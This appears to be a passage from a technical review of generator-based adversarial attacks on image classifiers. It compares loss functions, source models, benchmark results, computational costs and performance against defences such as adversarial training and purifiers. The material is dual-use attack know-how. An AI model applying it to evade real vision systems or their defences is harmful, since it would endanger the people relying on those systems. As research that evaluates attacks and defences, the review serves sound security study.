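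The margin loss from the CAAD attack has no κ, but its gradient shrinks as the source model becomes more confident in its error. With two classes, the loss's slope with respect to the gap between their logits is 2p(1 − p), where p is the original class's probability. The slope is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.02 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The small slope at 0.99 gives this loss the same weakness on confidently classified images as other losses based on probabilities. It still worked well on Inception v3, perhaps because few of the clean predictions were that confident.

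### Several classifiers in one loss

For their competition entries, Dong and colleagues trained through ten classifiers and minimised a weighted sum of the losses:

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀L₁₀

The weights balance the size of the gradients from different classifiers. PolyNet and one of the adversarially trained networks had a weight of 0.5, and the other eight had a weight of 1.

Fixed weights alone don't stop the generator from concentrating on whichever classifier is easiest to fool. The researchers noticed that once an image fooled a classifier, it became much more effective against that classifier within a few iterations. They therefore put a floor under each margin loss:

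max(γ, L), with γ = −0.9

When the wrong class leads by more than 0.9 in probability, the loss is constant and that classifier contributes no gradient.

The slope formula above shows why this could matter. Suppose one classifier gives the original class a probability of 0.05, so the wrong class already leads by 0.9, while another still gives the original class 0.99. The first has a slope of 0.095 and the second has a slope of 0.02. Without the floor, the classifier that the generator has already fooled would have almost five times as much influence on training as the one it hasn't.

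The floor has the opposite purpose to a large κ. With two classes, a probability lead of 0.9 is a lead of about 3 logits, compared with 200 in TREMBA. Stopping at 3 might hurt transfer with only one source model. With ten source models, the generator can focus on the classifiers it doesn't yet fool, which may be a better way to find a perturbation that transfers. The paper doesn't report a run without the floor.

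The paper also does not measure how the ten-model version transfers. The margin generator fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 99.8% of images and an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 99.7%, but both were among its source models. In the competition, the margin entry came second and the feature entry third. This ranking agrees with the single-source results and is presumably a better guide than the success rates on source models to how the attacks fared on other people's classifiers.

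Huang and Zhang also varied the number of source models, starting with VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, then adding GoogLeNet and finally ResNet-18. They found that using more source models improved transfer for TREMBA and for two per-image attacks.

*CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares two generators that used the same source models. Its own generator takes the target class as an input, so one network can handle all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The loss adds two terms, the cross-entropy for the target class and a penalty on changes to the class activation map, which marks the parts of an image that support a class. During training, a dropout layer also sets random parts of the perturbation to zero so that the attack doesn't depend on any one part.

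CAG and GAP used the same basic network design and were trained through ResNet-18, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121. On these source models, GAP reached the target 98.1% of the time and CAG 97.7%. On three unseen models, GAP's rate fell to 85.7% and CAG's to 94.6%.

This comparison changes the loss, the inputs and the dropout together. Phan and colleagues tested only the dropout separately, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 as the only source model. Average success on five unseen models rose from 83.8% without dropout to 89.2% when dropout removed 30% of the perturbation. The largest gain was on VGG-11, where success rose from 66.5% to 77.8%. With three source models, they saw less overfitting and reduced the dropout to 10%.

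The three unseen ImageNet models were ResNet-34, VGG-13 and DenseNet-169, each a close relative of one of the source models. They were also trained on the same data and classes as the source models. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) notes that most tests of transfer assume the attacker knows the target's training data and classes, which a real attacker may not. High success against a larger version of a source model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on an unknown system.

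### Attacking the first layer

Networks with different architectures may still process an image similarly in their first layer. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) averaged the feature maps in each layer and compared them across classifiers with SSIM. In the first layer, VGG-16 scored 0.94 with VGG-19, 0.58 with ResNet-18 and 0.57 with ResNet-152. The scores with the two ResNets dropped to 0.29 and 0.17 in the second layer and were almost zero by the sixth.

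They took GAP's generator for universal perturbations and trained it to minimise

−α · H(true class) − (1 − α) · log‖A₁(x + δ)‖₂

where H is the cross-entropy and A₁ is the average of the source model's first-layer feature maps. The second term rewards strong activation in the first layer. It doesn't compare the altered image with the clean one, so its gradient is generally nonzero even when the perturbation is zero.

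With strong activation alone (α = 0), the average fooling rate on the source models was only 7.0%, compared with 91.3% at α = 0.7 and 84.7% for cross-entropy alone. VGG-19, which cross-entropy alone fooled on only 71.9% of images, accounts for most of the gap between the last two. Without it, the averages are 90.5% at α = 0.7 and 89.0% for cross-entropy alone.

The researchers then used α = 0.7 to test transfer, with an L∞ limit of 10.

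| Source and unseen model | GAP | With first-layer loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to VGG-19 | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-16 | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 to VGG-19 | 70.4% | 82.4% |

The new loss transfers better in all four cases, by 6 to 16 percentage points. The first-layer term may not be responsible, because Hashemi and colleagues also replaced GAP's logarithm of cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. They tested other values of α only on the source models, so they don't show how well cross-entropy alone transfers.

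The choice of source model matters more than the loss. Under the new loss, perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of images, while those from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-152 on only 36.3%. The first-layer similarity between the two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this gap. An older iterative method for universal perturbations had a published fooling rate of 63.4% from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, well above the rates of both generators in that direction.

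### Tests on newer architectures

Most of these experiments predate vision transformers. Wu and colleagues more recently compared the relativistic loss with BIA, a feature-based attack, using the same four source models for each. The table averages each method's fooling rates over six convolutional networks and over six other models, five of which Wu and colleagues class as transformers. The perturbation limit was 10.

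| Source model | Relativistic, convolutional | BIA, convolutional | Relativistic, other | BIA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 69.8% | 79.7% | 21.0% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 83.9% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 84.7% | 34.5% | 66.5% | 17.8% |

Neither loss is better overall. BIA leads when the source model is VGG-19, and the relativistic loss leads by a wide margin when it is the transformer. BIA's usual source models are convolutional, so its way of choosing features may not suit a transformer. On six adversarially trained models, the order partly reverses, with the relativistic loss about 8 points ahead when the source is ResNet-152 and BIA 3 points ahead when it is DenseNet-169.

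With the relativistic loss, replacing VGG-19 with the transformer as the source model more than triples the fooling rate on the second group and also raises it on convolutional networks. No change of loss has as large an effect when the source model is convolutional.

Transfer also depends on how the source model was trained. With DSVA's loss fixed and only the transformer changed, features from DINO and MAE transferred better to every unseen model than features from a transformer trained with labels. When the generator was trained with both DINO and MAE, weighting them equally worked best, although reducing DINO's share to 30% made little difference.

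Output and feature losses can also work together. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) combines them in a physical attack on object detectors, which succeeded 82.1% of the time on unseen convolutional models and 80.0% on unseen transformers. Removing the feature loss lowered these rates by more than 13 and 15 percentage points, respectively, while removing the output loss lowered them to between 40% and 50%. As in the first-layer experiment, disrupting features helped an attack that already had an output loss but was much less effective alone. Using four source models instead of two also improved transfer.

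Training against more models doesn't always help. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) trains generators against systems that let vehicles and other agents share what their sensors detect. Generators trained against several systems of one type still failed to break UniTrans, which uses a transformer to translate the shared data. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also found, on CIFAR-10, that perturbations from a network trained against one ResNet-18 transferred much better to other ResNet-18 models than to vision transformers.

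Transfer between the sensor-sharing systems was also lopsided. Generators trained against one of them, CodeFilling, transferred strongly to other systems, but no generator trained against another system worked on CodeFilling. Generators trained against HEAL worked on STAMP, and vice versa, with almost no loss of effect.

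## Independent comparisons with other generators and with iterative attacks

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who tested their own method against older ones. Independent tests support one of their findings, that Nakka and Salzmann's mid-level feature loss usually transfers better than other generator losses. The claim that generators transfer better than iterative attacks is less secure, because the result depends heavily on which iterative attacks researchers include.

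### The 2026 benchmark

In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The source model was ResNet-50 unless they named another, and untargeted iterative attacks took ten steps. The table gives success rates averaged over three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and over four vision transformers.

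| Attack | Kind | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level features | Generator | 99.0% | 78.9% |
| Relativistic loss | Generator | 97.8% | 60.8% |
| DSVA | Generator | 90.0% | 53.0% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 86.7% | 23.8% |
| ADA | Generator | 82.0% | 32.2% |
| FAP | Frequency-aware | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 49.9% | 41.7% |
| OPS | Iterative | 98.7% | 94.8% |
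| DRA | Iterative | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| MEF | Iterative | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Iterative | 49.6% | 22.8% |

GE-AdvGAN edits the generator's gradients using copies of the image with altered frequencies, and ADA is meant to draw the classifier's attention to other parts of the image. FAP concentrates the perturbation on frequencies that many models rely on. DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), runs a separate search inside a diffusion model for each image, so it isn't a feed-forward generator.

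The generator trained with the mid-level feature loss outperforms the other generators on both kinds of network. DSVA beats it on only one of the seven models, the transformer ViT, by 56.3% to 53.5%.

The losses may not be the only reason for these differences, because some of the generators probably had different source models. The generator results are listed without a source model, which should mean that the default, ResNet-50, applies. But GE-AdvGAN and DSVA fooled ResNet-50 on only 68% of images, compared with 90% for VGG-16, and an attack normally does best on its own source model. DSVA was also designed to train through DINO and MAE.

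MI-FGSM performs far worse than the best generators, but newer iterative attacks have caught up. OPS, which applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes gradients, nearly matches the mid-level generator on convolutional networks and beats it by 16 points on transformers. MEF searches for perturbations that still work after small changes. DRA fine-tunes the source model before attacking, so it also requires training.

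In Wang and colleagues' overall average, which includes ResNet-50 and five defences, the mid-level generator reached 75.1%. Four iterative attacks that started from ResNet-50 did better: OPS (91.2%), DRA (86.4%), MEF (77.5%) and L2T (76.4%). L2T learns which image transformations to use at each step. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks of different kinds can be misleading, partly because attackers can combine some of them.

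### Two earlier benchmarks with different winners

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found that an iterative attack clearly outperformed generators. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, obtained some of their highest success rates with generators. Both groups used 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

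In the table, Li and colleagues' convolutional average covers ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3, and their transformer average covers four models. Zhao and colleagues' convolutional average covers DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and Inception v3, and their only transformer is ViT. The success rates for Li and colleagues are converted from the accuracy they report after each attack. The last row gives the best iterative result in each column.

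| Attack | Li: convolutional | Li: transformers | Zhao: convolutional | Zhao: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-level features | 90.7% | 18.8% | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| Relativistic loss | 58.7% | 13.9% | 98.7% | 82.1% |
| BIA | 73.7% | 9.0% | 94.4% | 50.3% |
| GAP | Not tested | Not tested | 78.2% | 34.8% |
| Best iterative attack | 93.2% | 54.2% | 95.0% | 73.3% |

Two differences in method probably explain most of the disagreement. Li and colleagues set the perturbation limit at 8, half the limit Zhao and colleagues used. They also strengthened the iterative attack by running it for 100 steps and combining momentum with added noise, resizing, shifting and randomly dropped patches of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tested each attack with only its main technique.

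With ResNet-50 as the source model, plain I-FGSM fooled the other models on about 12% of images, and the combined attack fooled them on 64%. A generator can therefore beat I-FGSM easily and still transfer worse than a well-built iterative attack. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) claims that its generator transfers better than iterative attacks, but this holds only for the attacks it tested.

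The mid-level feature loss is the best generator loss in three of the four columns, and the relativistic loss is best in the fourth, Zhao and colleagues' ViT. BIA does worse than the mid-level loss in every column, although *FACL-Attack* (2024) and other later work use it as the baseline to improve on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BIA loses information because it merges a layer's channels before comparing features.

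They also conclude that feature losses outperform output losses in general. Their main results don't fully support this, because the relativistic loss beats BIA on all four unseen models.

### Universal perturbations, with and without a generator

An attacker can also produce a universal perturbation without a generator by adjusting the pixels of one pattern directly over many training images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same losses and a limit of 10, and found no significant difference in fooling rate. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter more than whether a network produces the pattern.

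The best loss overall for untargeted attacks, and one of the simplest, lowers the cosine similarity between the classifier's logits for the clean and altered images. A margin loss did well in both targeted and untargeted attacks. GoogLeNet was harder to fool by transfer than VGG, ResNet or DenseNet models.

Weng and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet training images with photographs from Microsoft COCO and got similar results, so an attacker may not need the victim's training data to make a universal perturbation. These findings are now mainly of historical interest because the review focuses on convolutional networks.

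### Targeted attacks

Naseer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that generators were far better than per-image attacks at making unseen models predict a chosen class. Their generator, trained through VGG-19, made ResNet-50 predict the target class 47.1% of the time. They call this 771% better than the best per-image attack, which implies that attack succeeded about 5.4% of the time.

Naseer and colleagues' generator has since lost its advantage. In the 2026 benchmark, it averaged 29.9% across all the models and defences, while M3D, a newer generator, averaged 46.8%. M3D trains through two classifiers and penalises perturbations on which they disagree. L2T, which uses 300 steps per image, reached 56.6%. Naseer and colleagues' generator still did better than some older per-image methods, including one that directly raises the target's logit and averaged 14.8%.

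### When a generator pays for its training

Generators are fast once trained. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial examples, FGSM took 0.06 seconds and per-image optimisation took more than three hours. They mention that AdvGAN also needs training time, but don't say how much.

The number of images at which the generator breaks even is

N = training cost / (cost of attacking one image − cost of generating one image)

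Suppose AdvGAN took one hour to train. FGSM takes 0.00006 seconds per image and AdvGAN less than 0.00001, so AdvGAN would need to process between 60 and 72 million images before its total time, including training, matched FGSM's. Per-image optimisation takes at least 10.8 seconds per image, so AdvGAN would be faster overall after at most 334 images.

Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet generators each processed 128,000 images in training. To estimate how much computation this took, let one unit be the computation for one FGSM attack, which is a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, and assume that the generator is as large as the classifier. Generating an image then takes about half a unit. Training takes about three units per image, because it requires forward and backward passes through both the generator and the classifier, plus the classifier's output on the clean image. Training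 one generator therefore takes about 384,000 units.

| Per-image attack | Units per image | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 768,000 |
| Ten steps, one gradient each | 10 | About 40,000 |
| Ten steps, 20 gradients each | 200 | About 1,900 |
| 300 steps, one gradient each | 300 | About 1,300 |

A smaller generator would break even sooner, and longer training would delay the break-even point proportionally. Training for one full pass through ImageNet would multiply every figure by ten. The estimate also excludes trial runs to choose β and other settings.

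Training and running this generator thus takes more computation than ten-step MI-FGSM on a benchmark of 1,000 or even 5,000 images. It could take less than attacks that compute many gradients at each step, as some of the strongest recent ones do. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation attacks take, but they don't include this in their own results tables.

Comparisons between iterative attacks can also be distorted when one attack uses more gradients than another. Zhao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with images made using Inception v3. The VT attack, which adds noise to 20 copies of the image, succeeded 68.6% of the time. The older DI attack, which resizes and pads the image, succeeded 65.4% of the time with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

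If each generator can target only one class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 training runs. The generators would then have to attack about 1.3 million images to break even with a 300-step attack. *GAP++* (2020) avoids this by giving one generator the target class as an input, as CAG does.

### Classifiers with defences

Adversarially trained classifiers resist most generators. The next table compares results from the two benchmarks that include defences, both with a limit of 16 and ResNet-50 as the nominal source model. NRP and DiffPure are purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. DiffPure uses a diffusion model. Each figure is the share of images that the defended classifier mislabelled, and the "No attack" row gives its errors on clean images.

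| Attack | Zhao: adversarial training | Zhao: NRP | Zhao: DiffPure | Wang: adversarial training | Wang: NRP | Wang: DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.2% | 9.8% | 8.3% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| GAP | 21.7% | 2.0% | 16.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Relativistic loss | 26.0% | 3.9% | 62.0% | 42.1% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| Mid-level features | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.9% | 41.1% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
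| MI-FGSM | 22.6% | 49.4% | 21.4% | 40.6% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| RFA | 62.0% | 21.0% | 69.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| DRA | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 70.8% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| OPS | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 60.9% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

GAP scored 21.7% against adversarial training, slightly less than the classifier's 22.2% error rate with no attack, which is what an identity mapping would have scored. Wang and colleagues don't give error rates for clean images, but even plain I-FGSM scored 39.7% against their adversarially trained model. Most of the two generators' 41% and 42% is therefore probably ordinary error as well.

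Iterative attacks that changed the source model or relied heavily on random transformations broke these models more often. RFA uses a source model that was also adversarially trained, which may make its features more like the victim's. A generator could also be trained using such a source model, but neither benchmark tests this.

The results for purifiers conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that NRP stopped nearly all images from GAP and the relativistic generator, and that the classifier labelled these images, once purified, more accurately than purified clean images. Wang and colleagues found that about 70% of the relativistic generator's images still caused errors. The two benchmarks also rank the generators differently against NRP and report very different rates for the relativistic loss against DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defence can overfit to the kinds of attack used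 to develop it, but that alone wouldn't explain why the same attack and defence gave such different results in the two studies.

Generators were very effective against PubDef, a defence designed specifically to resist transfer attacks. The mid-level generator caused errors on 99.3% of images, compared with 48.7% for PGD. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with its own labels, the mid-level generator succeeded 94% of the time, while the iterative attacks succeeded 55% to 79% of the time.

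In 2018, Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against undefended classifiers and then tested its images on adversarially trained versions. It succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of MNIST digits and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the classifier and the type of training. It beat both FGSM and per-image optimisation in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%. The paper gives no error rates for the defended models on clean images, so some of these successes may be images the models would have misclassified anyway.

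AdvGAN was also entered in a public challenge to attack an adversarially trained MNIST classifier. It left the classifier with an accuracy of 88.93% with access to the model and 92.76% without, so it caused errors on only 11.1% and 7.2% of digits. The paper's wording, that AdvGAN "achieved" these accuracies, can make them look like success rates. The other attacks with access to the model were weaker, leaving accuracies of 95.2% for FGSM, 93.7% for PGD and 91.7% for per-image optimisation. AdvGAN ranked first in the black-box part of the challenge, among the entries reported at the time.

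A defence that resists transferred images may still be weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that the defended classifier may simply have different weaknesses from the source model. PixelDefend, an early purifier, had a reported accuracy of 75% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but stronger attacks reduced it to less than 10%.

### Other problems of measurement

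The benchmarks differ in which images they count. Li and colleagues used only photographs that all their test models labelled correctly, so every error in their results comes from an attack. Zhao and colleagues required correct labels from four undefended convolutional networks, but not from ViT or the defended classifiers. Wang and colleagues counted every wrong label, including those the model had also given before the attack, which a fooling rate would leave out.

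Researchers often test rival generators under unequal conditions. *FACL-Attack* retrained GAP, downloaded a pretrained generator for the relativistic loss, and reimplemented the mid-level method. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* removed the mask from the sparse generator TSAA so that it could change the whole image. A poor result would then reveal little about how TSAA performs as designed.

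A generator's success rate also depends on the perturbation limit used in training. Most generators were trained with a limit of 10, even when the test allows 16. When Zhao and colleagues trained GAP with different limits and tested every version at the same one, the success rates varied substantially. Iterative attacks don't have this problem because they compute each perturbation under the test's limit. For sparse generators, researchers also have to decide whether the limit applies to every image or only on average, and this choice changed the ranking in Song and Jung's tests.

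Zhao and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks altered images more noticeably than PGD on five measures of image quality, even though all the attacks had the same L∞ limit of 16.

Some attacks that appear successful may also fail in practical use. Li and colleagues found that ordinary resizing and cropping raised the attacked models' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as normal image files before testing them, because rounding to whole pixel values can remove part of a perturbation.
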